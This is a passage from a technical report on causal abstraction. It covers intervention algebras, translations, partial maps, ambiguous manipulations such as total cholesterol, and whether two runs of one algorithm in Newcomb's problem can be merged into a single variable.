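
Soft interventions on single variables obey both laws because each new mechanism replaces the old one. In the algebra they form, a variable's "value" is the mechanism assigned to it.

Some interventionals that are not soft interventions also obey both laws. In Geiger and colleagues' example, each operation fixes one decimal digit of a whole number and leaves the others as the old mechanism computed them. Counting the units digit as digit 0, fixing digit p at q changes the value as follows:

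new value = old value − (old digit p) × 10^p + q × 10^p

If the mechanism returns 472, fixing the tens digit at 5 gives 472 − 70 + 50 = 452. Fixing the units digit at 9 as well gives 459, in either order. Fixing the tens digit at 5 and then at 1 gives 412, the same as fixing it at 1 alone. So the digits behave like separate variables, although the model contains only the whole number.

A hard intervention on the number can't set one digit and leave the others free, because it fixes every digit. A soft intervention could replace the number's mechanism with one that computes 452 instead of 472, but it would also erase any earlier edit to the units digit. Digit-fixing operations solve the problem in the earlier example, where no hard intervention on the four-valued variable could set one of its two binary digits and leave the other free.

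### Translations

A *translation* redescribes a model in new variables without losing information, as when we write a number as its digits. It requires a one-to-one map between the states of the old variables and those of the new ones. To find the new mechanisms, we convert the new variables' values into old ones, apply the old mechanisms, and convert the results back.

Setting a new variable corresponds to an interventional on the old ones. This interventional computes the old variables' values with their original mechanisms, converts them to the new variables, overwrites the chosen variable and converts the result back. Geiger and colleagues prove that interventionals built this way always form an intervention algebra and that the translated model is always an exact transformation of the original.

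Their example is a small network that computes whether two binary inputs, X1 and X2, are both 1. Its intermediate variables, Y1 and Y2, hold the inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees:

- Y1 = X1 cos 20° + X2 sin 20°
- Y2 = −X1 sin 20° + X2 cos 20°

The output Z undoes the rotation, adds the two results and is 1 if the sum is 2. Neither Y1 nor Y2 alone stores an input. If we translate the model by rotating the intermediate variables back, we get new variables, W1 and W2, with W1 = X1 and W2 = X2. Z is then 1 exactly when W1 + W2 = 2. With both inputs at 1, the two ways of intervening compare as follows:

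| Intervention | Y1 | Y2 | W1 | W2 | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.28 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W1 ← 0 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y1 ← 0 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.56 | 0 |

Setting W1 changes Y1 and Y2 by the amounts needed to keep W2 fixed, whereas setting Y1 changes both W1 and W2 to values that no input produces.

Geiger and colleagues want this extra freedom for neural networks because researchers think that different concepts often share neurons, as the sum and difference of two activations do in the earlier example. Dividing the neurons into separate cells then cannot isolate a concept, but dividing the translated variables might. Lorenz and Tull formalise this procedure as a translation followed by a constructive abstraction. They prove that the combination is a strong abstraction in their sense, which requires every high-level hard intervention to have a low-level counterpart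 but allows that counterpart to be a more general intervention.

A translation can also produce a single variable that changes the answers of both runs together. Suppose we replace P and A with two variables: C, which equals P, and D, which records whether the two runs return the same answer or different answers. This loses no information, since C and D determine P and A. Without interventions, C is f(x) and D is "same". Setting C to "two boxes" leaves D at "same", so both runs return "two boxes" and the payoff is $1,000, as the coarse model with F requires.

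This translation does not show that the two runs have anything special in common, because we can redescribe any two binary variables in this way, including P and a lamp in another city. D also still affects the payoff. If someone sets D to "different" while C stays at "one box", the agent's run returns "two boxes" and the payoff rises to $1,001,000. We would therefore have to justify dropping D to get a model with F alone. The same freedom to redescribe is a problem for using abstraction under translation to test whether a physical system runs an algorithm.

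### Alignments and three operations

Unlike a translation, a constructive abstraction discards information. Geiger and colleagues use an *alignment* to describe what it discards. An alignment consists of the division into cells and, for each high-level variable, a map from the values of its cell to the values of that variable. The division and the maps together determine τ and ω.

Every alignment breaks down into three operations, performed in this order:

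1. Dropping variables (*marginalisation*) removes the cell of variables that the high-level model ignores and connects the causes of each removed variable directly to its effects.
2. Merging variables turns each remaining cell into one variable, whose values are the combinations of its members' values.
3. Merging values makes the new variable coarser by treating some of these combinations as the same.

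Only the first and third operations lose information. Merging values can improve an explanation, as an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo shows. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the target's being crimson caused the peck is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Abstract interpretation, a method of analysing programs in computer science, tracks only a coarse property of each variable, such as whether a number is positive. Geiger and colleagues treat it as a special case of constructive abstraction in which every cell contains a single variable.

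They illustrate all three operations with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, X1 and X2:

- Y1 = X1 − X2 if this is positive, and 0 otherwise
- Y2 = X2 − X1 if this is positive, and 0 otherwise
- Y3 = X1 + X2
- Z = ½(Y1 + Y2 + Y3)

Y1 + Y2 is the difference between the inputs and Y3 is their sum, so Z is the larger input. On the inputs 2 and 1, Y1, Y2 and Y3 are 1, 0 and 3, and Z is 2.

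Dropping Y3 changes the output's equation to Z = ½(Y1 + Y2 + X1 + X2). Merging Y1 and Y2 gives one variable, Y\*, whose value is a pair of numbers. Merging values then reduces the pair to one bit, which is 1 if Y2 = 0 and 0 otherwise. (The paper's printed rule uses the condition Y1 ≥ 0, which is true for every input.) The final model is much easier to read than the network. Y\* is 1 if X1 ≥ X2 and 0 otherwise, and Z equals X1 if Y\* is 1 and X2 if it is 0.

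Geiger and colleagues call this model a constructive abstraction of the network. It gives the right answer for every input, but it can fail when someone intervenes on the intermediate variables. On the inputs 2 and 1, setting Y1 to 3 and Y2 to 0 makes Y\* equal to 1, so the final model has Z = 2, but the network returns ½(3 + 0 + 3) = 3. Dropping Y3 causes another failure, like the one with the mass of the falling object. Setting Y3 to 5 on the same inputs maps to doing nothing in the final model, but it changes the network's output to 3.

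No other pair of fixed values for Y1 and Y2 would solve the problem with the merged variable, because the output Z equals X1 only when Y1 + Y2 equals X1 − X2, which changes with the inputs. A soft intervention that replaces Y1's mechanism with X1 − X2, even where that is negative, and sets Y2 to 0 makes Z equal X1 on every input. So a hard intervention on a high-level variable sometimes corresponds only to a soft intervention on low-level variables.

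We construct F with the same three operations. We drop the variable for the opaque box, merge P and A into a pair with four possible values, and reduce those four values to two. The value of F is obvious for the pairs in which the runs agree, but not for the two in which they disagree.

### Partial maps

Beckers and Halpern require the map for each cell to be total, meaning that it assigns a high-level value to every combination of values in the cell. Under their definition, F must have a value even when P is "one box" and A is "two boxes". Geiger and colleagues allow partial maps, which may assign no value to some combinations, so F can be undefined whenever the runs disagree.

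When τ is a partial map, it is less clear which low-level interventions have an image. ω is derived by applying τ to every state compatible with an intervention, and τ may be undefined on some of those states. Geiger and colleagues adopt a strict convention, under which the required equality fails if τ is undefined on even one of them. Under this convention, an intervention on a single run correctly has no image. For example, if only A is set to "two boxes", one of the compatible states has P at "one box", where F is undefined.

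Taken literally, however, the convention also leaves the empty intervention without an image, because the states in which P and A disagree are compatible with doing nothing, even though no context produces them. Ignoring the undefined states instead would be too lenient. The only remaining states compatible with setting A to "two boxes" have both runs at "two boxes", so overriding one machine would count as setting F.

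A better rule maps interventions one cell at a time. If an intervention leaves a cell alone, the corresponding high-level variable stays free. The intervention sets that variable only if it fixes the whole cell to a combination of values that has an image. Lorenz and Tull also map interventions by whole cells, although their maps are total. Under this rule, with a partial map for F, the empty intervention and both joint interventions have images, but an override of a single machine does not.

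### Preserving composition

An intervention on part of a cell often has no image, even if the map is total. The single vote in the election example is one such case, and *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) contains a similar one. Setting the rest of the cell as well can complete the intervention, so two low-level interventions without images can combine into one that has an image. The overrides of P and A combine in this way.

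If both interventions do have images, we would expect the intervention map ω to respect their combination, so that doing i and then j at the low level corresponds to doing ω(i) and then ω(j) at the high level. Lorenz and Tull point out that the literature uses a weaker condition, that ω preserve order, as Rubenstein and colleagues require.

The weaker condition, preserving order, permits some strange maps. Suppose ω sends joint interventions that make the runs agree to settings of F, and sends all other interventions on P or A to the empty intervention. This map preserves order because setting F extends the empty intervention. But two single-run interventions that each do nothing at the high level can then combine into one that sets F. A map that preserves composition cannot allow this, though it can leave ω undefined for single-run interventions, because the requirement applies only where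 ω is defined.

Lorenz and Tull show that constructive abstractions preserve composition automatically, as do constructive abstractions that follow a translation. They suggest that requiring this of ω in general may be more natural, but their definition of an exact transformation doesn't require ω to preserve either composition or order. Saulus and colleagues, who try to learn high-level models from low-level measurements, still require only that it preserve order. Requiring ω to preserve composition seems right if engineers are supposed to use it to find the high-level intervention that corresponds to a sequence of actions.

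### Soft interventions between levels

If we allow soft interventions at the high level, even an intervention on part of a cell can have an image. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a circuit that adds two bits. Its output has a carry bit, which is 1 if both inputs are 1, and a units bit, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The high-level model replaces these two output bits with the sum of the inputs, which is twice the carry bit plus the units bit.

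Suppose someone holds the units bit at 1. The carry still depends on the inputs, so the sum has no fixed value, but it does have a new mechanism:

sum = 2 × (first input × second input) + 1

A hard intervention on half of the cell becomes a soft intervention on the whole high-level variable because the sum has a different value for each of the four combinations of carry and units bit. F, by contrast, has no value for cases where the runs give different outputs, so no mechanism for F can describe holding A at "two boxes" while P remains at "one box".

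A soft intervention at the low level can also become a hard one at the high level. In another of Massidda and colleagues' examples, the low-level model multiplies two integers and the high-level model records only whether each number is even. Doubling the second integer's input makes that integer even, whatever the input was. This sets the high-level variable "the second number is even" to true.

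However, soft interventions at the high level can make ω ambiguous. Suppose the two integers are never both odd, and an intervention replaces their product with their sum. The sum is even when both numbers are even or both are odd, so the new high-level mechanism could be "the two numbers have the same parity". It could also be "both numbers are even", because the two mechanisms differ only when both numbers are odd, which never happens. We therefore cannot distinguish them by comparing the models context by context.

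Massidda and colleagues therefore require the mechanisms to agree for every combination of values, including those that no context produces. For 1 and 1, the sum is even but neither number is, which rules out "both numbers are even". The requirement makes ω unique. It also lets us compute the new high-level mechanism's output for any high-level values: we choose any low-level values that map to them, apply the altered low-level mechanisms and map the result to the high level.

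The two-run model has a similar gap, since P and A have the same value in every context. One rule might pay the extra $1,000 when A is "two boxes", and another when the opaque box is empty. These rules give the same payoff in every context, so only an intervention can distinguish them. If f(x) is "one box" and someone overrides only the agent's machine, setting A to "two boxes", the payoff is $1,001,000 under the first rule and $1,000,000 under the second.

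## Variables whose different realisations have different effects

Merging P and A into one variable would cause no trouble if every way of giving F a particular value had the same effect on the payoff. For most coarse variables, each value corresponds to several low-level settings, called its *realisations*. A model that contains only the coarse variable cannot represent the differences between these realisations, which matters if they have different effects. The standard example of realisations with different effects comes from medicine.

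### Total cholesterol

Doctors once regarded total blood cholesterol as an important factor in heart disease, so researchers put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Rubenstein and colleagues recount that some experiments found that more cholesterol lowered the risk of heart disease, while others found the opposite. The scientific consensus is now that blood contains two kinds of cholesterol. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) increases the risk and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) reduces it. A diet can raise total cholesterol by raising either kind.

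Causal modellers usually assume that when we set exactly one variable, it makes no difference to the rest of the system how we set it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), argue that this assumption often fails for variables defined in terms of others. They call the manipulation of a variable *ambiguous* if specifying its value leaves open the values of the underlying variables that do the causing. Total cholesterol is their main example, with invented numbers:

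| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 80% |
| high | high | high | 30% |

If we set total cholesterol to medium, the risk of heart disease becomes either 10% or 80%, depending on the HDL and LDL levels we choose. In an imaginary population where 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, the overall rate of heart disease is about 48%. Setting the total to medium could therefore greatly reduce the risk or greatly increase it. Among people whose total is already medium, 61% have heart disease, but neither way of setting the total produces that figure.

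Spirtes and Scheines think that someone asked about the effect of a medium total could reasonably give both figures, weight them by the probability of each realisation, or reply "can't tell". Giving only one figure would be misleading. But a randomised trial would give only one, and its data would not show that the result depended on how the experimenters had changed the total.

In the same model, HDL causes a second disease, whose risk is 20% when HDL is low and 90% when it is high. A diet that raises total cholesterol through HDL therefore makes this disease much more likely, while one that raises it through LDL does not. If manipulations may be ambiguous, the correct answer to how changing total cholesterol affects the disease is again "can't tell". If we instead assume that manipulations are unambiguous, we wrongly conclude that the change has no effect.

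### The abstract invariance condition

*Neural Causal Abstractions* states the requirement that total cholesterol violates, under the name *abstract invariance condition*: low-level settings that share a high-level value must have the same high-level effects. To check it, we take two low-level states v and w with τ(v) = τ(w). For each cell i, let f_i stand for the equations of the variables in that cell. Then for every context u we need

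τ_i(f_i(v, u)) = τ_i(f_i(w, u))

For every cell and every pair of states with the same image, we feed each state into the cell's equations and map the results to the high level. The two mapped results must agree.

A binary version of the cholesterol case fails this test. HDL and LDL are each 1 if high and 0 if low. Patients with high LDL and low HDL have a 90% risk of heart disease, and all other patients have a 10% risk. Total cholesterol is the sum of the two variables, so it is 1 whether only LDL or only HDL is high, although the risk is 90% in the first case and 10% in the second. A high-level model has only one probability of heart disease after total cholesterol is set to 1, so it cannot match both.

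The two realisations also have different effects in every individual patient. High LDL with low HDL causes heart disease in the 90% who follow the rule, and the reverse combination does not, while in the other 10% the effects are reversed. The averaging example failed in the same way because the settings (2, 0) and (0, 2) had the same average but opposite effects.

The binary model satisfies the condition if we replace the sum with the difference, LDL − HDL. The difference is 0 when both are low and when both are high, and the risk is 10% either way. We can also merge the values 0 and −1, since the risk at −1 is also 10%. This leaves a variable that records only whether a patient has both high LDL and low HDL.

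Whether that solution works depends on the numbers. In Spirtes and Scheines's table, the difference would group a combination that has a 40% risk with one that has a 30% risk. All four combinations in the table have different risks, so any coarser variable would violate the condition.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* proves that, for a given division into cells and a given τ, some high-level model matches all the low-level model's probabilities, including those for interventions and counterfactuals, exactly when the low-level model satisfies the condition or has the same probabilities as another model that does. We can construct the high-level equations by choosing any realisation of their inputs, applying the low-level equations and mapping the result up with τ. The condition guarantees that the choice of realisation doesn't change the high-level result.

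### When different realisations are harmless

A variable can have many realisations and still satisfy the condition. In a second example, Spirtes and Scheines change the risks so that the risk of heart disease depends only on the total: 10% if it is low, 30% if medium and 80% if high. There are two ways to set the total to medium, but both now give 30%. They call such an effect *determinate*. The total's effect on the disease that HDL causes remains indeterminate, because it depends on how we set the total. A variable can therefore be ambiguous with respect to one effect but not another, and a high-level model that satisfies the condition can stop satisfying it when we add a variable.

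*Neural Causal Abstractions* gives another harmless example, in which patients take a cancer drug in two doses a month apart. The high-level variable "treatment" is 1 if a patient takes both doses and 0 otherwise. In the model, all three ways for treatment to be 0 (missing the first dose, the second or both) leave the chance of recovery at 10%. Giving everyone both doses raises it to 50%, because the drug helps only the wealthier half of patients.

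Even when a variable's different realisations have the same effects, a model that fits the observed data can be wrong about interventions. Wealthier patients are more likely to take both doses and to recover, so about 85% of those who complete the treatment recover. A high-level model that attributes this figure to the drug matches everything researchers could observe without intervening, but it predicts that 85% would recover if researchers gave everyone both doses, when only 50% would. The invariance condition guarantees that a correct high-level model exists, but researchers still have to find it.

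Yablo's bird pecks at red targets, whether crimson or scarlet. If we replaced "red" with the broader variable "coloured", the condition would fail, because blue targets are also coloured and the bird ignores them. A variable with a separate value for every shade would meet the condition, even though the bird responds to crimson and scarlet in the same way. The condition therefore rules out variables that are too coarse, but not those that are finer than necessary.

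Yablo's idea of *proportionality* sets the other limit. A cause should include what the effect depends on and leave out what makes no difference to it. "Red" is proportional to the pecking, while "crimson" is too specific and "coloured" too general. In the binary cholesterol model, the proportional variable is "high LDL with low HDL". The philosopher James Woodward calls dependence *realisation-independent* when it holds however the cause comes about.

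Like the colour red, the output of a single run can normally be realised in different ways that have the same effects. Many patterns of voltage inside the agent's machine count as "two boxes", and a machine of a different design would have different patterns. These differences don't matter as long as the payoff depends only on the answer. Multiple realisation is therefore not in itself an objection to F, although F could be ambiguous if its definition covered runs that disagree.

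### Splitting the variable

The most direct way to deal with an ambiguous variable is to replace it with its components. Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that anyone reasoning about the causes of heart disease has to consider LDL and HDL separately. This removes the ambiguity, but the larger model requires more measurements and loses the simplification that motivated the coarse variable.

Researchers also have to know what to split, and those who manipulate total cholesterol may never have heard of LDL and HDL. Other data sometimes contain a clue. Among people with a medium total in Spirtes and Scheines's first example, about 36% of those with the disease that HDL causes also have heart disease, compared with about 77% of those without it, because the HDL disease is a sign of high HDL, which protects against heart disease. In the second example, where only the total matters, both figures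 are 30%. A researcher who had never measured HDL could notice the difference in the first example and suspect that total cholesterol combines components with different effects.

Spirtes and Scheines found that their existing algorithms for inferring causes from data still worked in these two examples if one weakened some of the conclusions. In other examples, no simple reinterpretation was enough. The data contained a warning in every such case they examined, but they had not found general conditions under which a warning would appear.

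It is also unclear where splitting should stop. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* gives the example of cataract surgery, which different doctors perform at different times of day, in different places and with slightly different equipment. Almost any variable would break up if we separated all its realisations. We want to separate only those that differ in their effects, but to identify those we must already know a good deal about the low-level model.

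### Restricting the interventions

Another option is to keep total cholesterol and limit how people may change it. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires modellers to state how they implement each high-level intervention at the low level. If they allow only diets with comparable effects on LDL and HDL, replacing the two variables with their total introduces less error than if they allow any diet.

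Suppose every permitted diet leaves HDL low. Raising total cholesterol from low to medium then means raising LDL, which in Spirtes and Scheines's table increases the risk from 40% to 80%. If every permitted diet instead leaves LDL low, the same change in the total lowers the risk from 40% to 10%. Two research groups with different lists of diets could reach opposite conclusions about total cholesterol, and each would be right about its own diets. Neither group's model would apply to a new drug that changed LDL and HDL in some other proportion. Both groups would also have to exclude a high total, because it requires both LDL and HDL to be high.

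There can be good reasons to restrict the interventions. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, suggest leaving out those that nobody can carry out or that correspond to nothing well defined in the real world. They also note that the choice of interventions constrains how coarse or fine a model can be. But a restriction can protect a model from refutation without making it more informative. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* points out that a model faces fewer tests when people can act in fewer ways, and that if they can only observe, every model that fits the observations is valid.

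Allowing only joint interventions on P and A is a restriction of this sort, and wanting a single variable is not enough to justify it.

### Averaging over realisations

Often we cannot list the permitted realisations because we do not know which one we are using. Beckers and colleagues observe that people may understand their own manipulations only at the high level. They suggest putting a probability distribution over the low-level interventions and comparing average results.

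Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, use this idea to construct high-level models when the invariance condition fails. They call an abstraction *lossy* if it merges settings with different effects. They expect lossy abstractions to be common because researchers rarely know the true low-level model well enough to check the condition, and because compressing data violates it whenever the lost information affects other variables. In their construction, a hard intervention at the high level becomes a soft intervention at the low level, with the realisation chosen at random.

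Their main example has two insurance companies that sell three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive.

| Plan | Price | Chance that a claim succeeds | Share of first company's sales | Share of second company's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cheap | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | cheap | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | expensive | 90% | 50% | 50% |

A data scientist who records only the price wants to know the effect of choosing a cheap plan. "Cheap" could mean plan 1 or plan 2, so the intervention is ambiguous. Xia and Bareinboim weight the two plans by how often each company sells them. Among the first company's cheap plans, 80% are plan 1, so the chance that a claim succeeds is

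0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

At the second company, only 20% of the cheap plans are plan 1, and the same calculation gives 26%. If the first company has 70% of the customers, the overall figure is 0.7 × 74% + 0.3 × 26%, or 59.6%.

The weights have to depend on the company, because otherwise the data scientist would make the same prediction for both companies' customers. But this changes the causal structure. In the low-level model, the company affects the success of a claim only through the plan, so it makes no difference once we set the plan. In the high-level model, the company still makes a difference after we set the plan to "cheap", because it influences which cheap plan a customer gets. The high-level graph therefore needs an extra arrow from the company to the claim. If the plan had a second effect, the graph would also need a hidden common cause of the two effects, because both would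 depend on which cheap plan the customer had.

Xia and Bareinboim reject the alternative of interpreting "cheap" as the plan each customer would have bought without the intervention. For someone who was going to buy plan 2 anyway, that would be plan 2. They reject this interpretation because it gives no answer for customers who would have bought the expensive plan, and because it relies on information that nobody can usually observe after the intervention.

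An average helps someone predict results across many customers if they expect the usual mix of plans, but it is much less useful to a customer who can choose between plans 1 and 2. Similarly, if we weight the two realisations of medium total cholesterol by how common they are in Spirtes and Scheines's population, the average risk is 61%, but any patient whose levels we set would have a risk of either 10% or 80%. The average would also change if doctors started to use a drug that works mainly through HDL, even if the effects of HDL and LDL on the heart stayed the same.

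### Concluding that the variable is not causal

One could also conclude that total cholesterol has no place in a causal model of heart disease. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* makes this claim precise by separating actions in the world from interventions in a model. An *interpretation* specifies which actions count as which interventions. Without one, a defender of total cholesterol can explain away any failed prediction by saying that the experimenters did not set only total cholesterol. If an action counts as an intervention only when its results match the model's predictions, no experiment can refute the model.

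Under a less forgiving interpretation, any action that gives total cholesterol the intended distribution counts as setting it. Suppose that LDL and HDL vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that a score for heart disease is 2 × LDL − HDL plus random noise. In observational data, people whose total is one unit higher have scores half a unit higher on average. A model in which the total causes heart disease therefore predicts that raising the total by 1 raises the score by 0.5. But raising LDL by 1 raises the score by 2, and raising HDL by 1 lowers it by 1. Either experiment refutes the model, even if the experimenters don't know that LDL and HDL exist.

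The reverse model, in which heart disease causes total cholesterol, predicts from the same data that raising the heart disease score by 1 raises total cholesterol by one sixth. But increasing LDL by 0.5 raises the score by 1 and the total by 0.5. So under this interpretation, no causal model of the two variables is valid in either direction.

However, this standard would also exclude many useful variables, since people can usually change a variable in many ways. A more lenient interpretation counts only the simplest actions that have the intended result. Suppose researchers pay volunteers to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and the volunteers also take up hard exercise to protect their health. The study would not measure the effect of smoking alone, and a natural explanation is that smoking and exercising is not the simplest way to take up smoking.

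But simplicity can be hard to define. In another of the paper's examples, a person chooses among six positions, with 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Odd positions earn a reward of 1 and even positions a penalty of 1. Someone who picks a left position at random has a two-thirds chance of the reward, so a model with only two variables, side and reward, predicts a two-thirds chance for anyone who goes left. If the simplest way to go left is to pick any left position at random, the model is valid. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the person always goes to position 2, the nearest, and gets the penalty, so the model is invalid. The model's validity therefore depends on a measure of simplicity that has to come from outside the model.

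Both people seem to change only which side they are on, yet the relation between side and reward differs between them. The choice of position acts much like a hidden common cause, since it determines both the side and the reward. The paper cites this as an instance of what Zhu, Budhathoki, Kübler and Janzing call *macro-confounding*, which can arise even when the low-level model has no hidden common causes.

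*What is causal about causal models and representations?* also raises an objection to causal abstraction. The theory identifies a high-level intervention by the low-level interventions that map to it, but we then need to know which actions count as those low-level interventions. If we appeal to a more detailed model to answer this, the same question arises for that model, and so on. The paper makes an exception for artificial neural networks because engineers build them to follow a known causal graph, which leaves little doubt about what it means to set one of a network's internal values.

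The two machines in Newcomb's problem are similar in this respect. It is clear how an engineer would override P or A, but less clear which of these overrides, if any, should count as setting F.

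## Merging two runs of one algorithm into a single variable

Whether overriding P or A counts as setting F depends on how we compute F from the two outputs. For the derivation, we assume that both runs are deterministic, share one input, and don't affect each other. We also make two small changes to the earlier model.

First, interventions cannot set a context, so let the input be an ordinary variable, X, that copies its value from outside the model. Second, let the payoff depend directly on P and A. The earlier model had a separate variable for the opaque box. If the high-level model dropped that variable, an engineer could empty the box by hand and change the payoff, yet Beckers and Halpern's rule would treat this as doing nothing. Every version of F would then fail for a reason unrelated to merging the runs. The low-level equations are now:

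- P = f(X)
- A = f(X)
- Payoff = $1,000,000 if P is "one box", and $0 otherwise, plus $1,000 if A is "two boxes"

The high-level model has three variables: X, F and the payoff. There are several ways to define F:

| P | A | Payoff | F equals A | Third value | Pair | Partial map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | $1,000,000 | one box | one box | (one, one) | one box |
| one box | two boxes | $1,001,000 | two boxes | split | (one, two) | undefined |
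| two boxes | one box | $0 | one box | split | (two, one) | undefined |
| two boxes | two boxes | $1,000 | two boxes | two boxes | (two, two) | two boxes |

A fifth version keeps the rule "F equals A" and restricts the interventions. The definitions of abstraction come from the published work. This report adds their application to these five versions, the repair that the partial map needs, the general condition at the end, and the small examples without a named source.

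### Acting on one run or on both

Wentworth's *Examples of Causal Abstraction* groups systems by their symmetries. One group contains systems with repeated components that are independent of each other given their common causes. A counterfactual can change one of these components or change all of them in the same way. Two runs of one algorithm are an extreme case, because the input determines both outputs.

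Decision theorists use both types of intervention. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Because the agents are identical and deterministic, their actions must match, although neither action causes the other. A causal intervention on one agent's action leaves the other's unchanged, like a single-run intervention. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarizes functional decision theory as choosing how all instances of one's decision function behave, which corresponds to a joint intervention.

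Wentworth's *Causal Abstraction Toy Model* illustrates merging such components with a medical sensor that measures a physiological quantity several times, with an independent error each time. The sensor displays the average of the measurements, plus a small error from starting and stopping. Wentworth first replaces the measurements with one variable whose value is the whole list, which changes only what we call a variable. Wentworth then replaces the list with its average, which discards information.

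Setting the average means setting all the measurements at once. Many lists of measurements have the same average, but it does not matter which is chosen, because the measurements affect the display only through their average. Wentworth observes that setting a single measurement does not easily correspond to anything in the abstract model.

The average can still lose information about the quantity itself. Suppose each error is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1. Readings of 4.1 and 5.9 have the same average as two readings of 5, but they show that the true value is between 4.9 and 5.1, whereas two readings of 5 show only that it is between 4 and 6. Two runs of f do not have this problem if nobody intervenes, because P and A are then equal and either one contains everything the pair could reveal about X.

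When someone intervenes, merging the runs causes more problems than merging the measurements, because the payoff depends on P and A in very different ways, while the display gives every measurement the same weight.

### Letting F equal the agent's output

Suppose that F is simply the agent's output, so the state map τ keeps X, A and the payoff and ignores P. Beckers and Halpern's rule then determines which high-level intervention, if any, each low-level one corresponds to. In a context where f(X) is "one box", four cases matter:

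| Low-level intervention | High-level intervention | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A ← two boxes | F ← two boxes | $1,001,000 |
| P and A ← two boxes | F ← two boxes | $1,000 |
| none | none | $1,000,000 |
| P ← two boxes | none | $0 |

The last row has no high-level counterpart except doing nothing, because fixing P leaves every combination of X, A and the payoff possible.

In the first two rows, F ← "two boxes" would have to give a payoff of both $1,001,000 and $1,000, so no equation for the payoff can match both rows. The last two rows conflict in the same way, since doing nothing would have to give both $1,000,000 and $0. The high-level model is therefore not a strong abstraction, and so not a constructive one either.

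If we let F equal P instead, only the dollar amounts change. In the same context, overriding only the predictor's machine pays $0 and overriding both machines pays $1,000, and both interventions now count as F ← "two boxes". We could also let F be "two boxes" if at least one run returns it, or only if both do.

All four rules fail for the same reason. Each combination of P and A has its own payoff, so if F has a value for every combination but fewer than four values, it must merge at least two combinations with different payoffs. An engineer who can set both machines can produce either combination, so the invariance condition fails. Forbidding overrides of a single machine would not help, because the engineer could still set both machines to different values.

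*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) notes that many low-level interventions may be compatible with one high-level intervention, and bases its comparison on one of them. If F equals A, the result depends on which low-level intervention we pick. Setting both runs to "two boxes" gives the $1,000 that the original coarse model predicts. Setting P to "one box" and A to "two boxes" also counts as F ← "two boxes", but it pays $1,000,000 more.

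### A third value for disagreement

When the runs disagree, each of these rules sets F to the output of one of them. We could instead give F a third value, "split", for both kinds of disagreement.

Single-run interventions then no longer contradict the model. Setting A to "two boxes" leaves F with two possible values, "two boxes" and "split". No hard intervention on F leaves exactly those two open, so the intervention on A has no image. But an engineer can still set both machines, and F ← "split" is then an ambiguous manipulation, like setting total cholesterol to medium. The payoff is either $1,001,000 or $0, depending on which machine returns which answer.

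We can see the problem in the payoff equation. Let p be 1 if P is "two boxes" and 0 otherwise, and define a in the same way for A. The payoff in dollars is

1,000,000 − 1,000,000p + 1,000a

The three values of F record how many runs return "two boxes" (none, one or both). As in the averaging example, a total is enough only if every component has the same coefficient. Here the coefficients are −1,000,000 and 1,000, so the total is not enough.

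A third value works if it doesn't matter which run produced which result. Suppose two machines compute the same checksum, a short number that helps detect errors in data, and an alarm sounds if their results differ. Overriding either machine's result with a different one sets off the alarm. A variable that records the common result, or "split" if the results differ, therefore gives a constructive abstraction.

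For Newcomb's problem, we might average over the two kinds of disagreement, as Xia and Bareinboim do for cheap insurance plans. They weight each realisation by its probability given the variables that influence it. But once we know X, the probability that the runs disagree is zero, so the formula for the weights divides zero by zero. We would have to get the weights another way, such as by guessing which machine an engineer is likelier to override. Equal weights give an average payoff of $500,500, but if the engineer only overrides the agent's machine, the payoff would always be $1,001,000 or $0, depending on f(X).

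### Keeping the pair

We can remove the ambiguity by giving each kind of disagreement its own value, so that F is the pair (P, A). This is the first of Wentworth's two steps, putting the whole list in one variable.

The result is a constructive abstraction. Setting both machines sets F, and the value of F determines the payoff. Overriding only one machine corresponds to a soft intervention on F, not a hard one. Holding A at "two boxes" replaces F's equation, F = (f(X), f(X)), with F = (f(X), "two boxes").

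But this F is just P and A under one name, not the return value of f. The algorithm returns either "one box" or "two boxes", and no input makes it return "one box on the predictor's machine and two boxes on the agent's". The number of possible values of F also doubles with each added run, although the algorithm has not changed. With ten runs, F has 1,024 possible values, of which at most two can occur without an intervention.

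### Allowing only joint interventions

The rule "F equals A" failed because low-level interventions with different effects had the same image. We can avoid this by allowing only joint interventions, settings of X, combinations of these, and the empty intervention. The high-level equations are those of the original coarse model, with X in place of x.

This model is a τ-abstraction. Every combination of values for X, F and the payoff is the image of some low-level state, provided that the payoff keeps all four of its possible values. The two models can use the same contexts. It remains to check that they agree under each allowed intervention:

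- If nobody intervenes, P, A and F all equal f(X).
- If someone sets X to x′, they all equal f(x′).
- If someone sets both runs to the same value, F has that value too.

In each case P and A agree, so the payoff comes from the first or last row of the table, as the high-level equation requires. Setting X as well as both runs changes nothing further, because X affects the payoff only through the runs. The abstraction is not strong, because a strong one would also have to allow the separate interventions A ← "two boxes" and P ← "two boxes".

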